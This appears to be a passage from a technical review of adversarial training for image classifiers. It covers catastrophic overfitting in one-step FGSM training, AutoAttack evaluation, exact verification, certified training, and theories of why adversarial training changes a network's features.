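If the gradient is misleading only very close to the clean image, starting elsewhere might be enough to make one-step training work. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) start each perturbation at a random point in the ε-ball, take one FGSM step of size α, and clip the result back into the ball. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

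| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The best one-step version trained in 12 minutes, compared with 69 for 7-step PGD, and its weaker search reduced robustness by less than five percentage points. But a small change in the step size eliminated that robustness.

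Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, so collecting more images would not help. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run that collapsed around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

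Before the collapse, the network resisted PGD nearly as well as FGSM, even though it was trained only on FGSM corners. The average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss. This fits the min-max view, and a learned list of corners does not explain it. After the collapse, the enumeration view fits, because the network behaved exactly like one that had learned such a list.

### Too few kinds of perturbation, or too weak a search

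Wong and colleagues offer an explanation close to the enumeration view. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by the full ε, so training includes no smaller perturbations, and they suggest that training examples need to span the whole ball. As evidence, they report that the perturbations PGD finds against a collapsed network tend to lie between the clean image and the edge of the ball, whereas those it finds against a robust network lie near the edge.

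Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether FGSM training fails because its perturbations lack variety. They ran 10-step PGD as usual but then moved each perturbation to a corner of the ball, so that the network trained only on corners, as in FGSM training. It reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM training. Lack of variety was therefore not the problem, since training on corners alone was enough when the search had picked corners with a high loss.

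They argue that the random start helps for a duller reason, which is that it makes the perturbations shorter. Take α = 10/255 and follow one pixel in units of 1/255. It starts anywhere between −8 and 8, moves 10 in the harmful direction, and stops at 8 if it would go further. Five eighths of pixels end at exactly 8, and the rest end evenly spread between 2 and 8. The root-mean-square change is then

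√(⅝ × 8² + ⅜ × 28) ≈ 7.1,

where 28 is the mean square of a number spread evenly between 2 and 8. With α = 16/255, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM, and training collapses in the same way.

Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 does about as well as FGSM with a random start, as expected if the perturbation's length is what matters. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with the random start, and only 36.4% with the full step of 8/255. A shorter perturbation helps because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate closer to the image.

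### How one filter can hide an attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how good that approximation is using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball, averaged over images. It is 1 when the loss is linear across the ball and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In the run described above, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

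Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. On a clean image, most of the ReLU units fed by this filter received negative input and returned zero. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient at the clean image doesn't pass through units that are off, so FGSM could not account for what those units would do once the perturbation switched them on. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to a single filter in deep networks.

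The same reasoning explains why the problem appears late in training. FGSM searches well at first, and training later makes it search badly. Gradient alignment is provably at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights, and it was measured at about 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18.

Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. Networks trained this way did not collapse even at ε = 32/255 or over 200 epochs, which is good evidence that misaligned gradients cause the failure. The penalty makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. Without the penalty, the random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets.

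Later work mostly agrees about the random start. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) did without it and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network recovered each time. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delays the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative to GradAlign that needs less computation and adds noise to the image itself instead of to the perturbation.

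Researchers agree less on how to fix catastrophic overfitting. The 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues still lists it among the four major challenges for adversarial training, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on second-order attacks for fast training, still runs the random-start method and GradAlign with the settings recommended in 2020.

### A hundred thousand random starts

PGD training does better because it searches better, but that doesn't show how close the search comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues examined this in 2017 by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the losses were much lower in the adversarially trained ones.

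The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball (a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255), and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle. The ball therefore contains a great many separate local maxima of similar loss, and an adversarially trained network has a low loss at all the ones PGD found. Training can have included only a few of them, so this result is hard to explain if the network is correct only near the perturbations it was trained on.

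Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network robust to PGD should resist any attack that uses only gradients. They presented this as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Random starts are poor at ruling those out. Suppose that the search climbs to a higher peak only from some region that takes up a share p of the ball. All 100,000 starts miss the region with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is still 5% when p is 0.00003. In 3,072 dimensions, even a region that spans 99% of the range of every pixel takes up only

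0.99^3072 ≈ 4 × 10^−14

of the ball. The experiment therefore shows what gradient searches usually find, not the height of the highest peak.

Small differences in loss between runs can also affect accuracy, because an image counts as misclassified if even one run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was 93.2% accurate under a single 40-step run but 89.3% accurate under 20 runs of 100 steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a CIFAR-10 network. A longer search of 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 1,000 random starts lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

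### AutoAttack

Restarting PGD does not help if every run fails for the same reason. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one such failure. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and revealed much lower robustness.

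Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that fail in different ways:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- The same search with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's by the spread of the top scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
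- FAB, an existing attack that also uses gradients.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, here up to 5,000 times per image.

These attacks don't need to be tuned for a particular defence. Croce and Hein applied them to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. Adversarial training was one of the few approaches that nobody had broken. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it to score more than 120 defences.

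Surviving Square Attack is good evidence that a PGD-trained network's robustness does not depend on gradient masking. But even surviving all four attacks does not prove that the network is robust.

### Exact verification

For small networks, a proof can replace the attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the fact that each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off. The number of on-off patterns is therefore finite, even though there are infinitely many perturbations. Within each pattern the network is linear, so its worst perturbation is easy to find.

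Suppose that a unit's input x must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u for every perturbation in the ball. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = x. A standard solver for mixed integer programs takes these constraints for every such unit, and the limits on each pixel, and looks for a perturbation that scores a wrong class above the right one. If the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists for that image.

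With n undecided units there are up to 2^n patterns, so the method depends on keeping n small. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the bounds l and u for every unit. If both have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off within the ball and needs no variable. In a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU units, trained with PGD on handwritten digits, an average of 546 units per image remained undecided at ε = 0.1.

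They compared the results with PGD for both PGD-trained networks and networks from certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst loss instead of the loss an attack finds. A range in the last column means the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | PGD | 0.1 | 96.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
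| MNIST, convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 99.0% | 95.9% | 92.8–95.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Certified | 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Certified | 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified | 8/255 | 27.1% | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

For the first network, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The network provably classifies 90.3% of the test images correctly under all of the infinitely many perturbations in the ball, although its training used only a tiny fraction of them. PGD's overstatement grows to nearly ten points at ε = 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball.

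One-step training passes the same check. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and verified them at ε = 0.1. Verified accuracy was 96.7% after PGD training and 96.8% after random-start FGSM training, less than one and a half points below accuracy under PGD in both cases. At ε = 0.3 the verification would have taken too long. (Allen-Zhu and Li have proved, for a simplified network, that training on one-step perturbations can protect against all others of the same radius.)

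These are the strongest results in favour of the min-max view, but they come from an easy data set. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Nothing comparable exists for the large CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD.

### Certified training

PGD returns a loss that is at most the true maximum, so a network can lower that loss by making the search miss the worst perturbations. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is low for a training image, no allowed perturbation of that image has a high loss, and this guarantee does not depend on the quality of any attack.

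The simplest way to get such a bound is interval arithmetic. The program starts with the range of values each pixel may take, computes a range for each unit in the first layer, and continues through the network to the class scores. The resulting bound always holds but is often loose, because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. The certified networks in the table were trained with a tighter bound based on linear programming.

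A loose bound penalises a network for errors it could never make, so training favours networks that are easy to bound. The certified version of the 4,804-unit network averaged 121 undecided units, against 546 after PGD training, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image instead of 136. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this simplicity did little harm. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network classified only 27.1% of clean images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network was far more accurate on both clean and attacked images, but its robustness was not proven.

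In 2020, Wong et al. and Croce and Hein both judged that certified methods did not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training at large perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. Those judgements are six years old, and the networks in the table are among the earliest of their kind, so neither establishes how the two methods compare in 2026.

### Which predictions hold

The enumeration view correctly describes training with attacks that search badly. Training on perturbations generated for other networks protects against similar perturbations and little else, and a network that has collapsed under FGSM training resists FGSM but no stronger attack. But the view wrongly attributes the collapse to FGSM trying only the corners of the set, since training on corners alone works when PGD picks them. It also fails to predict the robustness to PGD that FGSM training produces before the collapse,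 or the verified accuracy of small networks.

The min-max view explains all of these cases by whether the training attack comes close to the worst loss. Its weakness is that nobody can check this exactly for a large network. A new attack can still lower the measured accuracy of a PGD-trained network by several points, and the evidence that no attack will lower it much further is years of failed attempts rather than a proof.

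## What adversarial training changes inside the network

A network may withstand perturbations that were absent from training because training made many local corrections, each fixing its outputs around particular training images, or because training changed its representation, the patterns that its units respond to. The enumeration view suggests local corrections, but neither it nor the min-max view shows which explanation is right, because both constrain only the network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on every perturbed input have the same robust risk, even if they compute those outputs differently. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to examine the weights or test the network on inputs that training did not constrain.

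### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which accurate and robust classifiers must rely on different patterns. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1. (The artificial data that Balcan and colleagues used later have a similar design.)

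With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, each weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time, but their average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies more on the weak features than on the strong one. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.08 can shift the mean of that average to −0.04y, so that its sign is wrong more than 99.9% of the time, but a change of that size barely affects the strong feature.

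Tsipras and colleagues prove that more data can't remove this conflict. If a classifier's clean error rate is q, its robust accuracy is at most pq/(1 − p). The argument concerns inputs where the strong and weak features disagree:

1. On clean data they disagree when the strong feature is wrong, which happens for a share 1 − p of inputs. A classifier with error rate q can side with the strong feature in at most a share q/(1 − p) of these cases.
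2. When the strong feature is right, the adversary can reverse the weak ones and produce exactly the same kind of disagreement.
3. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it is right in at most a share q/(1 − p) of the attacked cases, which make up a share p of all inputs.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. Adversarially training a linear classifier with a hinge loss makes the strong feature determine its predictions, so its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

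The same work tests a popular version of the enumeration view, in which adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation because it adds the most confusing examples. If that were its only effect, clean accuracy should rise. It did when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but with more data the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary ones, so they had also lost something useful.

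*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, defines the distinction generally. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still positive or zero when each input gets the allowed δ that makes this value lowest. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. For each weak feature above, the average is about 0.04 on clean data and −0.04 under attack, so the feature is non-robust, like the second feature in the earlier two-feature example.

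### Learning from labels that look wrong

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Find a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class.
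4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The table gives accuracy on those test images. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
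| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. A network could not have learned the correct classes from what a person sees in these pictures, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the label on ordinary images. With random targets, a perturbation might also add a trace of a robust feature, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule is a harder test because it consistently pairs the visible content with the wrong class, so a network that relied on that content would do worse than guessing.

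In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a new training set. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer, then gave it the label of x. Ordinary training on these images, with no adversary, produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set, even when its architecture differed from the first network's. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

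This result is hard to explain if robustness comes mainly from local corrections. The new network never trained on a perturbation chosen to fool it, and it became robust because fragile patterns no longer helped it predict the labels in its training data. However, the robust patterns it learned came from an adversarially trained network, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can pass them on, but not that it can find them unaided.

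Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes with normally distributed features. Adversarial training leaves the estimated means alone but replaces each variance v with a larger value, approximately

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. A linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so ordinary training gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. With λ = 10, the ratio falls to about 1.7. In this model adversarial training turns a fragile feature down gradually instead of removing it.

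Some adversarial examples don't fit the account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and no network could learn ordinary classes from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. Local corrections would be a reasonable way to fix them. Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural image features are, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, so robust and non-robust features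 are entangled.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, locate the fragile part inside the weights of each unit. They assume that every input is a sum of a few building blocks plus noise:

x = z₁M₁ + … + z_dM_d + noise.

The M's are d perpendicular unit vectors. Only about k of the coefficients z are non-zero, and those are between 1/√k and 1 in size. The label is the sign of a₁z₁ + … + a_dz_d, where the a's are fixed numbers of similar size. This is the sparse-coding model, a common simplified description of images, text and speech.

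Suppose d = 10,000, k = 28 and every a is +1 or −1. A linear classifier can compute the label's formula directly, and its score is typically around 1. But a perturbation of length 0.03, spread evenly over all 10,000 directions, changes each coefficient by 0.0003 and the score by 3. A robust classifier ignores every coefficient smaller than about half of 1/√k, or 0.09. The perturbation then affects the score only through the 28 or so coefficients present in the original input, and changes it by less than 0.01.

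A ReLU unit can do this thresholding. In Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network, each hidden unit has a weight vector w and adds

ReLU(w·x − b) − ReLU(−w·x − b)

to the output, where b is the threshold. Ideally, each w would point along a single building block. They prove that after clean training, many units instead have weights of roughly the form

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d)·(sum of a_iM_i over all the other building blocks),

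up to constants and small factors. They call the second term a dense mixture. In the example, each building block in it has a coefficient of only about 0.003. An ordinary input contains few of the building blocks, so the mixture responds to it weakly, at a level of about k/d. A perturbation of the same length along the mixture gets a response of about k/√d, which is 100 times as large.

The mixture builds up because gradient descent follows any direction that agrees with the label on average. The label is defined as the sign of the sum of the a_iz_i, so every step adds a little of the direction a₁M₁ + … + a_dM_d to each unit. This hardly affects the outputs on clean inputs, so training on the clean loss doesn't remove it. More data doesn't prevent the mixture, which would appear even if training started from pure building blocks. Its direction depends on the data and not on the random initial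 weights, which explains why a perturbation that fools one such network also fools others.

Adversarial training supplies inputs that contain the mixture direction. On these inputs the mixture raises the loss, so gradient descent removes it. On this account, adversarial training removes a small contamination from almost every feature, rather than learning new robust features or discarding old non-robust ones.

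### One-step training that protects against everything

Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem is the result about one-step training mentioned in the previous section. It rests on several assumptions:

- The data follow the sparse-coding model, for instance with k = d^0.36, and the number of training examples is a large enough polynomial in d.
- The network has two layers and somewhat more than d hidden units. Training changes only the hidden weights, while the output weights stay fixed and the thresholds follow a set schedule.
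- Clean training comes first, followed by adversarial training with the fast gradient method, the ℓ2 version of FGSM. The perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant.

After the clean phase, an adversary with this budget can make the network misclassify nearly every input. After the adversarial phase, the share of new inputs for which any perturbation within that budget causes an error tends to zero as d grows. The total squared change in the weights during the adversarial phase is a vanishing fraction of their squared length.

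Here one perturbation per input at each update is enough, although the covering argument implied that a list would need exponentially many entries to protect a whole ball. Learning to resist that one perturbation removes a direction that made the network vulnerable everywhere. For other attacks that meet some mild conditions, the theorem guarantees robustness only to the attack itself, since a poor search may not expose the mixtures. So, depending on the search, the same model can produce either attack-specific robustness, as in the enumeration view, or general robustness, as in the min-max view.

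A second theorem shows that robustness in this setting requires the features to change. It concerns the neural tangent kernel, a simplified network in which training can reweight a large set of random features but cannot alter them. Even without noise, when a linear classifier could separate the clean data perfectly, no such model with polynomially many units does much better than guessing against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/k^100. The same holds for polynomials of any fixed degree. (The printed theorem sets k = 1/d^c, evidently a slip for d^c, since k counts building blocks.) Adversarial training makes the ReLU network robust to far larger perturbations, of about 1/k^1.76. The theorem agrees with the earlier finding by Mądry and colleagues that robustness needs more capacity.

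### What the weights of real networks show

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-34, both trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the absolute cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If purification occurs, this value should be low (for instance, below 0.2) between a unit's random initial weights and its trained weights, and high (for instance, above 0.8) between its weights after clean training and its weights after adversarial training. They report this pattern for most units in both networks.

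Researchers studied ResNet-34 one layer at a time. For each layer, they trained the whole network adversarially, froze the layers below the chosen one, and reset the rest to random weights. They then trained the reset layers, first on clean images and then on adversarial ones. Clean training gave over 80% clean accuracy but no robustness, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. Adversarial training then raised robust accuracy above 42%, while clean accuracy stayed above 65%.

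The measurements support a change spread across the features more than a separate patch for each image, but calling the change "small" understates it. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36% of a weight vector's squared length in new directions. The experiment's design also makes the weights more likely to stay similar, because the adversarial phase started from the clean-trained weights and ended as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that with longer training, individual units may drift too far to compare, and two units may swap roles.

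Starting adversarial training from clean-trained weights does not otherwise seem to distort the outcome. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust and 73.7% clean accuracy from clean-trained weights, compared with 45.7% and 71.6% from random weights.

Two further measurements fit the theory. On average, combining about 4% of the robust AlexNet's first-layer features is enough to reconstruct an image. Reconstructing the perturbations that fool a clean-trained network takes many more robust features than reconstructing those that fool an adversarially trained one. The perturbations that fool the adversarially trained network also look more like parts of real images.

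### Features that compete during training

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) reach a different conclusion about clean training. They treat images as sets of patches and give each class one robust and one non-robust feature. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. The adversary can perturb an image enough to replace the weak feature with that of another class, but not enough to hide the strong one.

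A network can reach almost zero clean loss using either robust or non-robust features alone, so which kind it learns depends on the speed of learning, not on the clean loss. Let A and B measure how strongly a unit's weights point along the robust and non-robust features. Early in clean training, A grows in proportion to A² times the sum of the cubed strengths of the robust patches, and B grows in proportion to B² times the same sum over the non-robust patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one robust patch has strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches have strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster. Once B is large, the loss is close to zero and A grows little after that.

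Adversarial training starts the same way. Once B is large enough for the attack to exploit, a budget of 1.2 can cancel patches of strength 1, so B stops growing. Patches of strength 2 keep at least (1 − 1.2/2)³, or 6.4%, of their effect on learning, so A continues to grow and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, robust accuracy began to rise after this change, which came at about 150 epochs. Before then, the network was perfectly accurate on clean data but had no robustness. Li and Li prove that training on one-step perturbations in this model makes the network robust to all perturbations within the budget.

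They tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they built one set of images from a standard network's features and another from an adversarially trained network's. Networks in standard training mostly learned to classify the first set. Adversarial training limited this learning and improved accuracy on the second set. The comparison is partly circular, because the "robust" features used to judge one adversarially trained network came from another.

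In Li and Li's analysis, a network trained on clean data learns mostly the wrong features, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's it learns the right features with some contamination. The results differ because the two papers make different assumptions about the data. Both proofs cover shallow networks and one-step attacks, so neither establishes which description fits a deep network trained with PGD. In both analyses, adversarial training changes features shared by many images, which is why it protects inputs that were not in the training set.

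### Perturbations that change what people see

If adversarial training leaves a network with features closer to those people use, perturbations that fool it should sometimes affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* with four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to perturb photographs with attack budgets of up to 30. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

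A budget of 30 is ten times the middle training budget but still modest. Spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values, it changes each by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even at this size, perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations made using the budget-3 network, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category with the same budget did no better than the baseline.

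More adversarial training did not always bring the network closer to people. The network trained with a perturbation budget of 3 matched human answers better than the budget-1 network, but perturbations from the budget-10 network disrupted people less than perturbations of the same size from the budget-3 network. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second budget-3 network.

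Neither the list of training perturbations nor the min-max objective covers changes of size 30, so neither view predicts this result. The result suggests that what the network learned inside the small ball affected its features well beyond it. If training had only corrected the network near each training image, there would be no reason for larger perturbations to resemble a different animal. The result also limits how large the perturbations used in training can be, because beyond some size the original labels are no longer correct.

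### Noise that a network classifies with confidence

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked much further from the data. For each class, they studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled up to a million images from each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passed 0.9.

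They measured the size of these sets mainly by their participation ratio. The program finds the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is n. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, the result is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one of them.

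The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robustness, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the network's samples look like noise to a person.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. They calculate this for a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 510 for d = 10 and 2 for d = 3,060.

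Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their sets lay farther from random noise. The most robust had a ratio of about 250. One network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognisable samples of horses, dogs and deer, the classes where its ratio was lowest (80 to 140), but only noise for most classes. The one-step network of Wong and colleagues, with 43.2% robust accuracy, had ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000 and produced no recognisable samples. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

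The correlation does not establish that lowering the ratio would make a network robust. The 18 networks also differ in architecture, size and training data, any of which could affect both quantities. The fixed threshold could also contribute to the correlation. Robust networks typically assign correctly classified photographs a probability of only 0.6–0.7, while ordinary networks often exceed 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 selects a more extreme set for robust networks. A better test would be to reduce the ratio directly and then measure robustness.

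If a network's output varies continuously, all these sets have the full dimension of the image space in the strict sense, because any image above the threshold can change slightly in every direction and stay above it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. Photographs are only a proxy for the images people recognise, which also include drawings and distorted pictures.

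The findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, who also started some perturbations from pure noise. People chose the intended category for these images 70% of the time, but they had to pick one of nine, so they could choose "dog" for an image that looked more like a dog than a crab without looking much like a dog. For some categories, the images were often unconvincing.

The falling ratio is further evidence that the representation changes, because corrections near the training images would not obviously affect how a network classifies noise far from them. The min-max objective does not explain the fall either, because a network could have zero robust risk and still classify distant noise as a cat with complete confidence.

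## New data and other kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training depends on the training images and the perturbation set S, both fixed in advance, whether it is viewed as enumeration or as min-max optimisation. A complete list of perturbations covers only the training images, and solving the min-max problem limits the loss only for perturbations in S. The trained network will receive new images, and an attacker may use perturbations outside S.

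### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes in which one example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for robustness. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = ym + σz,

where m is a fixed list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, z is random noise with variance 1 in every entry, and σ sets the noise level. The learner doesn't know m. It averages yx over its n examples and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier.

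Suppose d = 10,000, the entries of m are +1 or −1, and σ = 5. With one training example, the margin y w·x on new inputs averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier makes fewer than one error in 10,000. If an adversary can change each entry of an input by up to ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier linear case. The weights contain the noise of the single training example as well as m, so their average absolute value is about 4.1 instead of 1. The attack therefore lowers the margin by about 20,300, and the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. If w were exactly m, the margin would fall by only 5,000 and stay well above zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the average absolute value of the weights to 1.5, and the error rate under attack falls to about 0.4%.

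The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on clean inputs, but an adversary can choose a perturbation that makes the noise in all the weights add up. After n examples, this noise is about σ/√n per weight, so ε·σ/√n has to be small, and n has to grow as ε²σ². One example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ² is at most proportional to √d. At that limit, robust learning needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected error rate under attack is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

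The proof of this lower bound uses a single perturbation per class, and the adversary does not need to adapt it to the classifier. The extra examples are therefore not the price of a long list. (The log k bounds from the enumeration view allow for this, because for linear classifiers they already start from about d examples, far more than √d.)

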